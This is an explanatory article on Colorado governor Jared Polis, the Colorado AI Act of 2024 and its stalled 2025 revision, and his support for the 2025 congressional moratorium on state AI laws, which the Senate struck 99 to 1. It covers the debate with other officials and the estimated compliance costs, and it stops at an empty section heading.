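# Jared Polis and the federal moratorium on state AI laws

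## Colorado's AI Act and the governor's reservations, May 2024 to May 2025

Jared Polis, a Democrat who has governed Colorado since 2019, started internet companies in the late 1990s and later served in Congress. In May 2024 he signed the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), the first broad U.S. state law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. A year later he backed a Republican proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. Most Democrats and state officials opposed it. Colorado legislators postponed the state's act in August 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it had taken effect.

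In the letter he attached to the 2024 act, Polis was already asking Congress for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. How far preemption reaches depends on what Congress writes. *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review, gives immigration as an example of the widest form, in which the federal government occupies the whole field and states may not make laws of their own. Under conflict preemption, federal law displaces only inconsistent state rules. Congress can also let states regulate on top of a federal scheme, as it did for parts of finance in the Dodd-Frank Act. It has had to make this choice many times over the past century as new technologies arrived, as Fu and Phillips-Robins point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025). When Polis signed the act, Congress had passed no bill regulating AI, according to Colorado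 Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*.

### How the act worked

The text Polis signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), focused on "consequential decisions", which it defined as those that significantly affected whether a Colorado resident could get schooling, work, credit or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, and at what price. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that its output helped with the decision and could change the result. Spreadsheets and spam filters fell outside the law unless someone used them in that way.

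The act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Both the developer of a high-risk system (the company that made or substantially modified it) and the deployer (the organisation that used it) had to take "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

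If an employer with 200 staff bought software that ranks job applicants, the vendor, as developer, would have had to give the employer a summary of the training data, the software's known limitations, and a description of how it had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it. The vendor would also have had to publish a statement about its high-risk systems. If it learned that the software had probably discriminated against someone, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

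The employer, as deployer, would have needed a risk management programme reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. It would have had to assess the software's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and to report any discrimination it discovered. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the programme and the assessments if, among other conditions, they did not train the system on their own data, but they would still have had to notify the people affected.

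The act treated job applicants as "consumers", according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024). Before the decision, the employer had to tell the applicant that it was using a high-risk AI system and for what purpose. If it rejected the applicant, the employer had to give the main reasons, including how much the AI had contributed and the type and source of the data it had processed. The applicant could then correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

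Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it but could still bring claims under other laws. A company that followed the act's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Companies that found and fixed their own violations while following a recognised risk framework had a further defence. The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, and the attorney general could write detailed rules in the meantime.

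### Passage

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, took much of the bill from one that James Maroney had written in Connecticut and hoped would be a template for other states. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that Connecticut's bill failed the day before Colorado's passed, after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. Rodriguez then had to proceed without Connecticut or drop his bill. Polis's administration was among those urging him to set up a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Attorney General Phil Weiser's office, however, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez had by then narrowed it by removing provisions on general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, The Denver Gazette reported.

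The House passed the bill 41 to 22 on May 8, 2024, the last day of the session. About six Democrats and most Republicans voted against it. The Senate, which had approved an earlier version 23 to 11, accepted the House's changes and passed the final text 28 to 7 the same day, according to the vote record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of the seven senators opposed were Republicans, so about half of the Senate's Republicans voted for a law that their party in Washington later tried to block.

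Business groups wanted Polis to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to him on May 7 that legislators had rushed it through without studying its effects or identifying gaps in existing law. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected to the bill's broad definition of AI and to its appeals provision. It argued that applicants could appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not know whether discrimination had occurred. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the enforcement provisions were very weak and the small-business exemption too wide. According to the Colorado Sun, which also reported the association's and Scherer's views, Polis told reporters in early May that he was willing to sign because the distant start date left ample time for improvements.

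### The signing letter

Polis signed the act "with reservations" on May 17, 2024, and explained them in a letter to the legislature. He found the act's guardrails, limits and long lead time "adequate for me to sign this legislation today", and he hoped it would further a national conversation. The rest of the letter was mostly criticism. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that agreed with him, compared the letter to a veto notice.

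Polis first raised the compliance burden, writing that the act created a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in Colorado, with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. He worried about the effect on an industry that was driving technological progress in the state. The word "all" was too broad, because the heaviest duties applied only to high-risk systems. A company whose AI played no part in consequential decisions had to do little more than tell consumers they were dealing with AI, and not even that where it was obvious. For companies with high-risk systems, though, the paperwork was as extensive as he described.

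Polis also objected to the act's treatment of intent. Anti-discrimination laws generally target deliberate conduct, he wrote, whereas this one was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reexamine the idea and to consider the effect of a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI alone. R Street agreed, arguing that existing agencies, rules and courts should be the first resort. The contrast with existing law is less sharp than Polis suggested. Federal employment law has long covered some unintended discrimination. For example, an employer can be liable for a hiring test that screens out far more applicants of one race if the job does not justify the test. The Colorado act, too, counted only differential treatment or impact that was "unlawful". Its larger novelty was the duty to look for such effects in advance, document the search and report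 the findings.

In the letter, Polis asked the bill's sponsors to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect, working with industry and others so that it did not hold back new technology in Colorado. He also appealed to Congress, writing that a patchwork of state rules could discourage innovation and competition and that the federal government should therefore "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* printed the passage at length. Polis described protecting consumers from discrimination as important work that the federal government was better placed to do. He wanted national protections to replace the state ones, and he called this "a needed cohesive federal approach". If Congress did not act, he wanted the legislature to amend the Colorado act in line with the evidence.

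### The joint letter of June 2024

Four weeks later, in an open letter of June 13, 2024, Polis, Attorney General Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Rodriguez, promised to revise the act before it took effect (State of Colorado, 2024). Local businesses had told them that a broad definition of AI, combined with compulsory disclosures, could raise costs, destroy jobs and make it harder to attract investment.

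Among other changes, the three men planned to narrow the law's definition to the riskiest systems and to shift the burden from small companies that only used AI in purchased software to the developers of that software. They also planned to look for other ways to make the state welcoming to technology startups.

The signers also proposed two changes to central parts of the act. They wanted to replace advance disclosure with ordinary enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after something has gone wrong. They also wanted to "make clear" that the right of appeal meant a right to take a complaint to the attorney general. The act as signed required the deployer to offer the appeal, with human review where feasible. Under the proposed change, the rejected job applicant in the earlier example could have complained to the attorney general, who might not have taken up the case, but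 would have lost the chance to have a person at the company review the decision.

Weiser and Rodriguez now joined the governor in arguing against a patchwork of state AI laws. In the letter, the signers described Colorado's law as a signal to Washington that states wanted a national framework, and said they did not want to create "one of 50 distinct regulatory frameworks". They promised to keep Colorado's rules consistent with those of other states and said they were open to delaying the act for that purpose. The letter did not commit Weiser or Rodriguez to supporting a federal ban on state laws in the absence of national ones.

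### The failed revision of 2025

A legislative task force on AI did much of the negotiating. A companion law of 2024 had enlarged it from 15 members to 17, adding an expert in generative AI and an advocate for people who had suffered discrimination by AI systems. The task force brought together the technology industry and consumer advocates, but they agreed on little, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

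Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, a House sponsor of the original act, introduced a revision on April 28, 2025, with nine days of the session left. Their bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), made substantial concessions to industry. It would have abolished the duty of reasonable care and the duty to warn the attorney general of discrimination risks. It would also have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, which partly addressed Polis's worry about a separate regime for AI. The bill would have exempted start-ups below certain revenue and investment limits from some disclosures, along with developers who released a model's parameters for anyone to use. Enforcement would have begun on January 1, 2027. The staff threshold for small deployers would have risen from 50 to 500 for two years before falling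 to 100 in 2029, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado's Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)* (2025).

But the bill kept the notices, the impact assessments and the appeals to the deployer that the June 2024 letter had put in doubt. It narrowed the appeals, excluding, for example, rejections for a job that someone else had already filled. It would also have required deployers to tell consumers more and to assess their systems for risks to disabled people's access, to privacy and to compliance with labour law.

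The bill reached a Senate committee on May 5, two days before the session ended. The hearing record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025), shows that the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the bankers' association and two national technology groups asked for amendments. The state labour federation, the AFL-CIO, was neutral. Its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, told senators that industry had received 90% of what it wanted but still could not agree internally. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association warned that the revised wording would make the law cover every approved or declined card payment. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had sat on the task force, called the bill a "last minute, poorly executed patch".

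Rodriguez had planned to amend the bill to delay the act's start by two months, to April 2026. The technology association wanted a delay to the end of that year. After hearing its objections, he moved to shelve his own bill, and the committee agreed by 5 votes to 2. He blamed an industry that had never been regulated and had fought this attempt to regulate it. Rocky Mountain Voice reported Titone's explanation that the companies were more interested in making the law disappear. The hearing only partly supports her account, because several groups there asked for amendments or more time, though a group that wanted repeal might also have started with those requests.

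The news appeared to catch Polis off guard. Asked about it that afternoon, he told The Colorado Sun that he had no update. Later that day he sent legislators a letter asking them to postpone the act until January 2027, so that businesses, consumer advocates and other states could work out a "balanced, future-ready framework". The letter did not ask for repeal. Other leading Colorado Democrats also signed it: Weiser, Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet, and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* notes that Bennet and Weiser were competing to succeed Polis as governor.

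It was too late to introduce a new bill, so supporters of delay chose an existing one, SB 25-322, which made technical changes concerning the attorney general's office. On the evening of May 6, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved an amendment to postpone the AI act to January 2027. Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, supported him. Titone opposed the amendment and began a filibuster. At about 10:20 p.m. the House majority leader, Monica Duran, won permission to limit debate to an hour, according to Colorado Politics (2025). Delay helped Titone because Colorado's constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on two different days before passing it, and only one day of the session remained. Her filibuster defeated both the amendment and SB 25-322 itself, Government Technology reported.

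The legislature adjourned on May 7 with the act's start date of February 1, 2026 still in place. Technology groups pressed Polis to call a special session. A US House committee was due to take up the proposed moratorium on May 13.

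## What the federal moratorium proposed and why Polis backed it, May to July 2025

On May 11, 2025, four days after Colorado's legislature adjourned, Republicans on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed to stop every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The ban was Section 43201 of H.R. 1, the tax and spending package called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The committee approved it 29 to 24 on May 14, according to *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the whole package 215 to 214 on May 22. The package's effects on taxes and spending drew far more attention than the AI clause, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

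### The House text

Section 43201 opened by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million, according to the version in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025). The department could use the money until September 2034 to replace its old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models and improve its cybersecurity.

The moratorium would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would have remained law, but states could not have enforced them until 2035.

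The moratorium's definitions covered much more than chatbots. An AI system was any tool that used AI "in whole or in part". An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". A fairly simple formula for ranking loan applicants could have met that definition. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that the ban would probably cover the law's profiling rules, although they never mention artificial intelligence. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, doubted that privacy laws would be struck down and predicted a big legal fight if anyone tried to use the moratorium against them.

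The main exception was for laws that made AI easier to use. To qualify, a law had to pass three tests:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, or streamlining procedures such as permits and zoning in a way that helped people adopt it.
- It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposed them or a general law imposed them equally on other systems with comparable functions.
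- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems that did not use AI.

Because the word "and" joined the tests, a law had to pass all of them to qualify for the exception. Before the floor vote, House Republicans added a separate exception for any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that this addition addressed enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

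### Why it was in a budget bill

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and most bills there need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority, so the moratorium could pass as part of it without Democratic votes. However, the Byrd rule limits reconciliation bills to budget matters. A senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only as a side effect of some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

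Republicans could cite the $500 million to argue that the moratorium belonged in a budget bill. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, described the ban as a guardrail to protect "the integrity of this project" from state laws, IAPP reported. The connection was loose, because the Commerce Department would have spent the money on its own systems and given none to the states, while the ban would have applied to every state unconditionally.

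The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the provision broke the Byrd rule. The office of Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, expected the Senate to remove it as clear policymaking, according to Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*. Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior lawyer in the Colorado attorney general's office, thought the clause was "very well written" and likely to survive. He was nearly right about the procedure, because the parliamentarian let a rewritten version through in June.

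### A rejected job applicant

The Colorado AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. If an employer then rejected an applicant because its screening software ranked her low, the Act would have required the employer to give her advance notice of the software's use, the main reasons for the rejection, and a chance to correct her data and appeal.

Under the moratorium, the attorney general could not have made the employer do any of this, and the act gave the applicant no right to sue. The employer's annual impact assessment and the vendor's duty to describe its training data would also have become unenforceable. Neither exception applied to the act, because it existed to regulate such systems and relied on civil enforcement. In *Policy analysis*, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the House text seemed to target laws like Colorado's.

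The moratorium covered only state and local laws, so federal anti-discrimination law would still have bound her employer. She could have challenged the software under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even if the discrimination was unintended.

Colorado's general anti-discrimination law is a harder case. It applies to hiring whether a manager or a program makes the choice, so a court might have found that it did not regulate AI at all. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium, told a House hearing on May 21 that states would be "free" to apply consumer-protection laws that did not target AI specifically. But if a court had decided that using the discrimination law against screening software amounted to "otherwise regulating" it, the main exception would not have protected the law, at least on a literal reading. Colorado did not pass the law to speed the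 adoption of AI, so it fails the first of the exception's three tests. The drafters probably meant to spare general laws, which they mention in the second test, but their wording would have let employers argue that the moratorium blocked such laws from applying to AI.

Pietragallo suggested that a state might also accuse a company of unfair or deceptive practices without using the words "automated decision making" in its complaint. That could have worked against a vendor that falsely advertised its software as free of bias, for example, but it would have done little for an applicant who never learned that software had ranked her. Although discrimination would have remained illegal, she would have lost the notice and explanation that might have led her to suspect it.

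### What Polis's office said

Polis's support became public soon after the House committee released its text. Westword's *States Will Keep Pushing AI Laws Despite Trump's Efforts to Stop Them*, a republished Stateline article, reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg in May that he backed the House proposal. In mid-May, IAPP quoted a spokesman saying the governor was "generally supportive" of a pause during which Congress could settle on national protections. IAPP did not say who had received that comment, so it may be the one Bloomberg reported. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reports that state lawmakers around the country were denouncing the idea at the time.

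On May 22, the day the House passed the bill, Polis's spokeswoman Shelby Weiman told Colorado Public Radio that he supported "pre-empting state law for several years" while Congress worked out "a true 50-state solution" that would protect consumers and encourage innovation. His office added that he would have preferred a moratorium shorter than ten years, but did not say how much shorter or make his support depend on the change.

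Polis's office gave its fullest explanation to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that had asked him about the reports and published the reply by early June. The office wrote that Polis "has said all along" that the best course was a strong national policy on AI consumer protection that superseded state law. It argued that a patchwork of state laws created a difficult regulatory environment and "would leave consumers worse off overall". It then repeated the sentence about several years almost word for word.

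Polis backed the moratorium but did not endorse the rest of H.R. 1. The Colorado Governor's Office later attacked the enacted bill in *Governor Polis Warns Of Raising Costs on Americans Ahead of Federal Shutdown* (2025) for taking away people's health care and increasing the deficit.

### The case for a pause

The office's statements were short, but there is a serious argument that differing state laws could burden small companies most. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. A start-up selling hiring software nationwide could have faced dozens of definitions of a high-risk system and as many kinds of impact assessment. Small companies often cannot spread the cost of compliance over many customers as large ones can. The Reason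 Foundation cited an estimate that complying with a California law similar to Colorado's would cost about $20,000 per company in the first year, though the California law applied to larger businesses.

If such costs kept small firms out of the market, consumers would have less choice and might pay more. People in states without AI laws would have no special protection. A good national law would help both groups, which is probably the best reading of the office's claim that a patchwork hurts consumers.

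Unlike Polis's office, Obernolte gave a reason why Congress should block state laws before writing its own. He said state legislators feel "creative ownership" of the rules they write, and he blamed them for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. On this view, the pause has to come first because every new state law gives more people a reason to oppose a national one.

Polis also had a reason specific to Colorado, although his office did not mention it. The legislature had just failed to revise or postpone the Colorado act, and the moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing it in February 2026.

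The argument depends on Congress using the time. Section 43201 neither required a federal AI law nor set a deadline for one. With state enforcement suspended for a decade, companies that preferred no rules would also have had less reason to negotiate national ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, disagreed with Polis about the order. She told a Senate hearing that Congress could not "call for a moratorium" until it had passed a preemptive law of its own, IAPP reported. Her state had passed a law to protect artists' voices and images from unauthorised AI imitation.

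### Whether he reversed himself

When Polis signed Colorado's act in 2024, his signing letter asked Congress for federal preemption, a plea the R Street Institute called perhaps the most remarkable part of the letter. The letter is strong evidence that he had not reversed his position when he supported a ban on enforcing the act a year later.

Polis changed his mind about what should happen while Congress deliberated. In 2024 he wanted national protections to replace Colorado's or, failing that, the state to amend its own law. In 2025 he was willing to suspend state laws first and wait for Congress to replace them. A federal standard of the kind he described in 2024 would have given the rejected applicant federal rights in place of her state ones, whereas the moratorium would have removed her state rights immediately, with no assurance of anything in return.

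The office's phrase "all along" is therefore accurate about Polis's support for a national policy that overrides state law, but it does not show that he had always favoured a pause on state laws without such a policy. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) made a similar distinction that December, reporting that he had "initially supported" the moratorium and still backed a national framework.

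### The Senate version and the 99–1 vote

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, released its own version on June 5. It kept the ten-year term but linked the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service. States wanted this money, so the ban was tied more closely to the budget than in the House text.

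The Senate version also made the ban look optional. The House version bound every state, whereas the Senate version tied the ban to broadband funding (Weiner, 2025, *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*). If the tie worked as the committee described it, Colorado could have refused the money and enforced its AI act. That would have served Polis's stated aim less well than the House version, since any state that refused would have kept its own rules, leaving part of the patchwork in place.

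The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disputed the committee's description, arguing that the plain wording of the June draft bound every state, including those that took no broadband money. A later draft provided an extra $500 million for states that complied, according to *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). This was separate from the House's $500 million, which was for the Commerce Department's computers.

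On June 21 the parliamentarian found that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, according to Tech Policy Press's tracker entry *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). But the amount at stake remained unclear. IAPP reported that she asked the committee whether a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would lose access to the new $500 million or to the whole $42 billion. The committee specified that it would not put the entire fund at risk, and she allowed the provision to stay, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Arnold and Bullock still saw a problem for existing broadband funding in the June 30 text, which they described in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025).

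By then the larger threat to the moratorium came from Republican senators. Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed it as federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting. Blackburn wanted it to exempt state laws on recording artists and child sexual abuse material. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have allowed some of those laws and shortened the pause, to five years according to Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation*.

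A five-year moratorium was closer to the "several years" Polis's office had mentioned in May, and it met his preference for less than ten. Neither he nor his office appears to have commented on it publicly. He may well have preferred it to the House text, but that is an inference from what his office said before the compromise existed.

The compromise lasted about a day. By the end of June 30, Blackburn had joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, as a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the provision entirely, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting against it. Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) calls the result "a clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium. That description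 is accurate, but the margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption, since even Cruz, who had promoted the provision, voted to strike it once the deal to save it had collapsed.

The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, and Trump signed it on July 4. Colorado's act was still due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

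## The disagreement with other Democrats and state officials

On May 5, 2025, Attorney General Phil Weiser signed Polis's letter asking legislators to postpone the Colorado AI Act. Eleven days later he sent Congress a letter opposing the moratorium that Polis supported. The attorneys general of Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont co-led the letter with him, and 36 others signed it, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs* (2025). The signers represented Republican states such as Arkansas, Kansas and South Carolina as well as California and New York. They objected that the House provision would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Weiser added that Congress's failure to lead on AI, data privacy and social media was "forcing states to act".

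### Opposition in both parties

The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents the legislatures of every state, opposed the moratorium. Its lobbyist, Tabin (2025), told Vermont lawmakers in *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* that this position was based on a resolution its members had approved unanimously in August 2024. The group's president, Wayne Harper, a Republican leader in Utah's Senate, repeated the objection in June 2025 (NCSL, 2025).

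On June 3, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the provision. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* (2025). Advocacy groups that favour AI regulation organised the letter, and the way they recruited signers probably partly explains the nearly even party split. But Republican opposition did not depend on these groups. *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a page on the Senate Commerce Committee's site, quotes 17 Republican governors who complained that Congress was "burying" the provision in a larger bill and taking away every state's right to regulate AI.

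The parties divided more sharply in Washington, at least at first. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported that senators split largely on party lines in mid-May. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, supported the House proposal because he thought a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be bad, though he was open to changing the text. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the case for overriding the states would be better if Congress had already passed a bipartisan AI law.

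Colorado's other leading Democrats either opposed the moratorium or withheld their support. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the Colorado act, called it "crazy" in an interview with Colorado Public Radio. She told States Newsroom that ten years was "astronomical" given how fast the technology was developing, and that a "free-for-all" would expose people to dangers nobody had yet thought of. She also valued state laws as trials that other states and Congress could learn from.

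Senator John Hickenlooper said the proposal "takes lawlessness to a new level", Privacy Daily reported. But he also told Colorado Public Radio that Congress should "set national standards for AI". He had not joined Senator Michael Bennet and other Democrats in asking the state legislature to postpone Colorado's act. His office said that, as a former governor, he knew such interventions from Washington could be unhelpful. In May, Bennet's office said only that he was monitoring the federal proposal. Both senators voted to remove the moratorium on July 1.

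### Who took Polis's side

Polis found most of his support among free-market groups. In *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called Colorado's act a "prime example" of the costly mandates that the moratorium could cover. Thierer would have preferred outright preemption. In *Gov. Jared Polis loves AI to death*, Jon Caldara, who runs the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, called the moratorium "a smart move Polis supported" and blamed Republicans for removing it. He was otherwise scathing about the governor, accusing him of signing a law he knew was bad.

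Business groups shared Polis's general concern. In 2024, a year before the moratorium existed, Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged state lawmakers to heed the governor's warning about a patchwork of state laws. When Republicans tried to revive the ban in November 2025, a political action committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal framework that would override state laws. PYMNTS's *Colorado AI Law in the Spotlight* (2025) also reports that over 200 state lawmakers, nearly two dozen of them from Colorado, wrote to Congress to oppose the revival.

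### Polis and Weiser

Weiser's position was much closer to Polis's than his role in the May letter suggests. Both men wanted Colorado's act delayed and revised, and they had warned against a patchwork of state laws in their joint letter of June 2024.

Weiser did not sign the letter against a moratorium that the National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress on November 25, 2025, on behalf of 36 attorneys general. He explained his position most fully in his own letter to Congress in late 2025. He joined his colleagues in rejecting a "blanket and broad moratorium" but was more willing to accept preemption. He wrote that if Congress adopted a "robust and protective" framework, it would be appropriate for federal law to displace state regulation in most areas, provided that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. He had proposed the same arrangement for data privacy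 in 2019, modeled on the Dodd-Frank Act.

He also criticized his own state's law, as Polis did. He gave its costs for companies that use AI in hiring as an example of the "unnecessary and burdensome costs" that state action could create.

Polis and Weiser disagreed about whether to preempt state AI laws before Congress wrote a federal framework. Polis's office wanted to override state law "for several years to give Congress time". Weiser wanted the framework first and thought broad preemption before then would be a mistake. If states passed bad laws, he wrote, the answer was "to improve them, not to block all states" from protecting consumers.

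Under Weiser's plan, the rejected job applicant would have kept her Colorado rights until a federal law replaced them. Until then, her employer would have had to comply with a state law that both Weiser and Polis considered flawed.

Polis and Weiser might have been closer on a short, narrow pause. Polis would have preferred a moratorium of less than ten years, and Weiser objected particularly to one that was lengthy and covered AI "in all contexts", though he never endorsed a limited pause.

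Weiser's job may also have influenced his view, because the moratorium would have limited his office's powers. The law firm Kelley Drye points out that state attorneys general had already resisted preemption in the federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024.

### Would a pause have made Congress act?

The 260 state lawmakers doubted that Congress would use a pause to write national rules, and cited its "long absence" from privacy and social media regulation. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, so they saw little reason to stop states from regulating AI until it passed a national AI law.

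Representative Obernolte drew the opposite lesson from privacy legislation. He blamed the failure of the latest federal bill on state legislators' attachment to their own laws. The resistance from state attorneys general in 2022 and 2024 fits his account.

But Congress passed no general privacy law in the some two decades of debate about online privacy before 2018, when California passed the first comprehensive state law. Obernolte may be right that state laws make a federal one harder to pass, but the absence of state laws was not enough to get one passed.

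Other precedents also favour Weiser's order. In a review of earlier technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement". One exception is the moratorium on internet taxes that President Bill Clinton signed in 1998, which Senator Ted Cruz planned to use as a model for his AI proposal, according to Privacy Daily. That moratorium was temporary at first, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. It supports the case for keeping states out of a new industry, but it is a poor precedent for Polis's purpose, because he wanted the pause to end with national consumer protections.

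Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, made a related objection at a meeting that IAPP covered. She said that suspending the states' rules was different from harmonising them, and called the moratorium a ten-year "free pass". Polis's office would presumably have answered that suspension was a step towards harmonisation, though the House text did not require harmonisation to follow.

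### What differing state laws would cost

The Reason Foundation credited its figure of about $20,000 per company to Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. It asked readers to imagine adding the rules of more states.

The number comes from an official estimate of what California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost, so it does not measure the cost of Colorado's act. Economists prepared the estimate, $21,874 to $32,810 per business, for the California Privacy Protection Agency, which was proposing new rules under the state's privacy act. It appeared in their assessment of several sets of rules (CPPA, 2024), and *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) repeated it.

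The economists assumed that a business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours, and multiplied the hours by an hourly wage of $91.14. They based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. They expected costs in later years to fall to 15% to 30% of the first year's.

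The figure is at best a rough guide to Colorado. The California rules would have let consumers opt out of automated decisions, a right the Colorado AI Act did not create. They also applied mainly to larger businesses, such as those with more than $28 million in annual revenue, whereas Polis worried most about start-ups. The economists tried to count only the work that existing law did not already require, so the full cost of compliance would have been higher.

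Rinehart called such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and suspected that this one was too low. He asked three AI chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours for the same rules. Their estimates ranged from 80 to 730 hours, or about $7,300 to $66,500 at the official wage. He also noted that small firms without developers to spare would have to hire contractors at much higher rates. His exercise shows how uncertain the official figure is, but it gives little reason to prefer the higher numbers, because the chatbots had no records of actual compliance.

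Multiplying $20,000 by the number of states would overstate the total cost if the states' laws overlap, because a company that already complies with one law would spend less to comply with the next. The California economists observed that companies subject to the Colorado act would already have to manage discrimination risks and give similar notices, which would reduce the cost of meeting California's rules. They could not tell by how much, so they did not lower their estimate.

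In a January 2026 commentary in Fortune, advisers at the law firm Dentons pointed out that states define "high-risk systems" and "consequential decisions" differently, so a company has to analyse the same product repeatedly. Their examples included PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, spent more than $344,000 on each deployment, and later closed. But a company that puts vehicles on public roads faces safety rules with no equivalent in the Colorado act. The example shows that a small firm can badly underestimate regulatory costs, but not how much a vendor of hiring software would pay.

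These costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI will take over some compliance work, and suggests that legislators could write rules that take effect only once AI can do most of that work. This would help small companies in particular, but it would not resolve conflicts between states' requirements.

Polis was right that differing state laws impose costs, and Weiser agreed with him. But nobody in the debate reliably estimated those costs or showed that they were high enough to justify suspending every state's AI laws for a decade.

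### Whether existing law was enough

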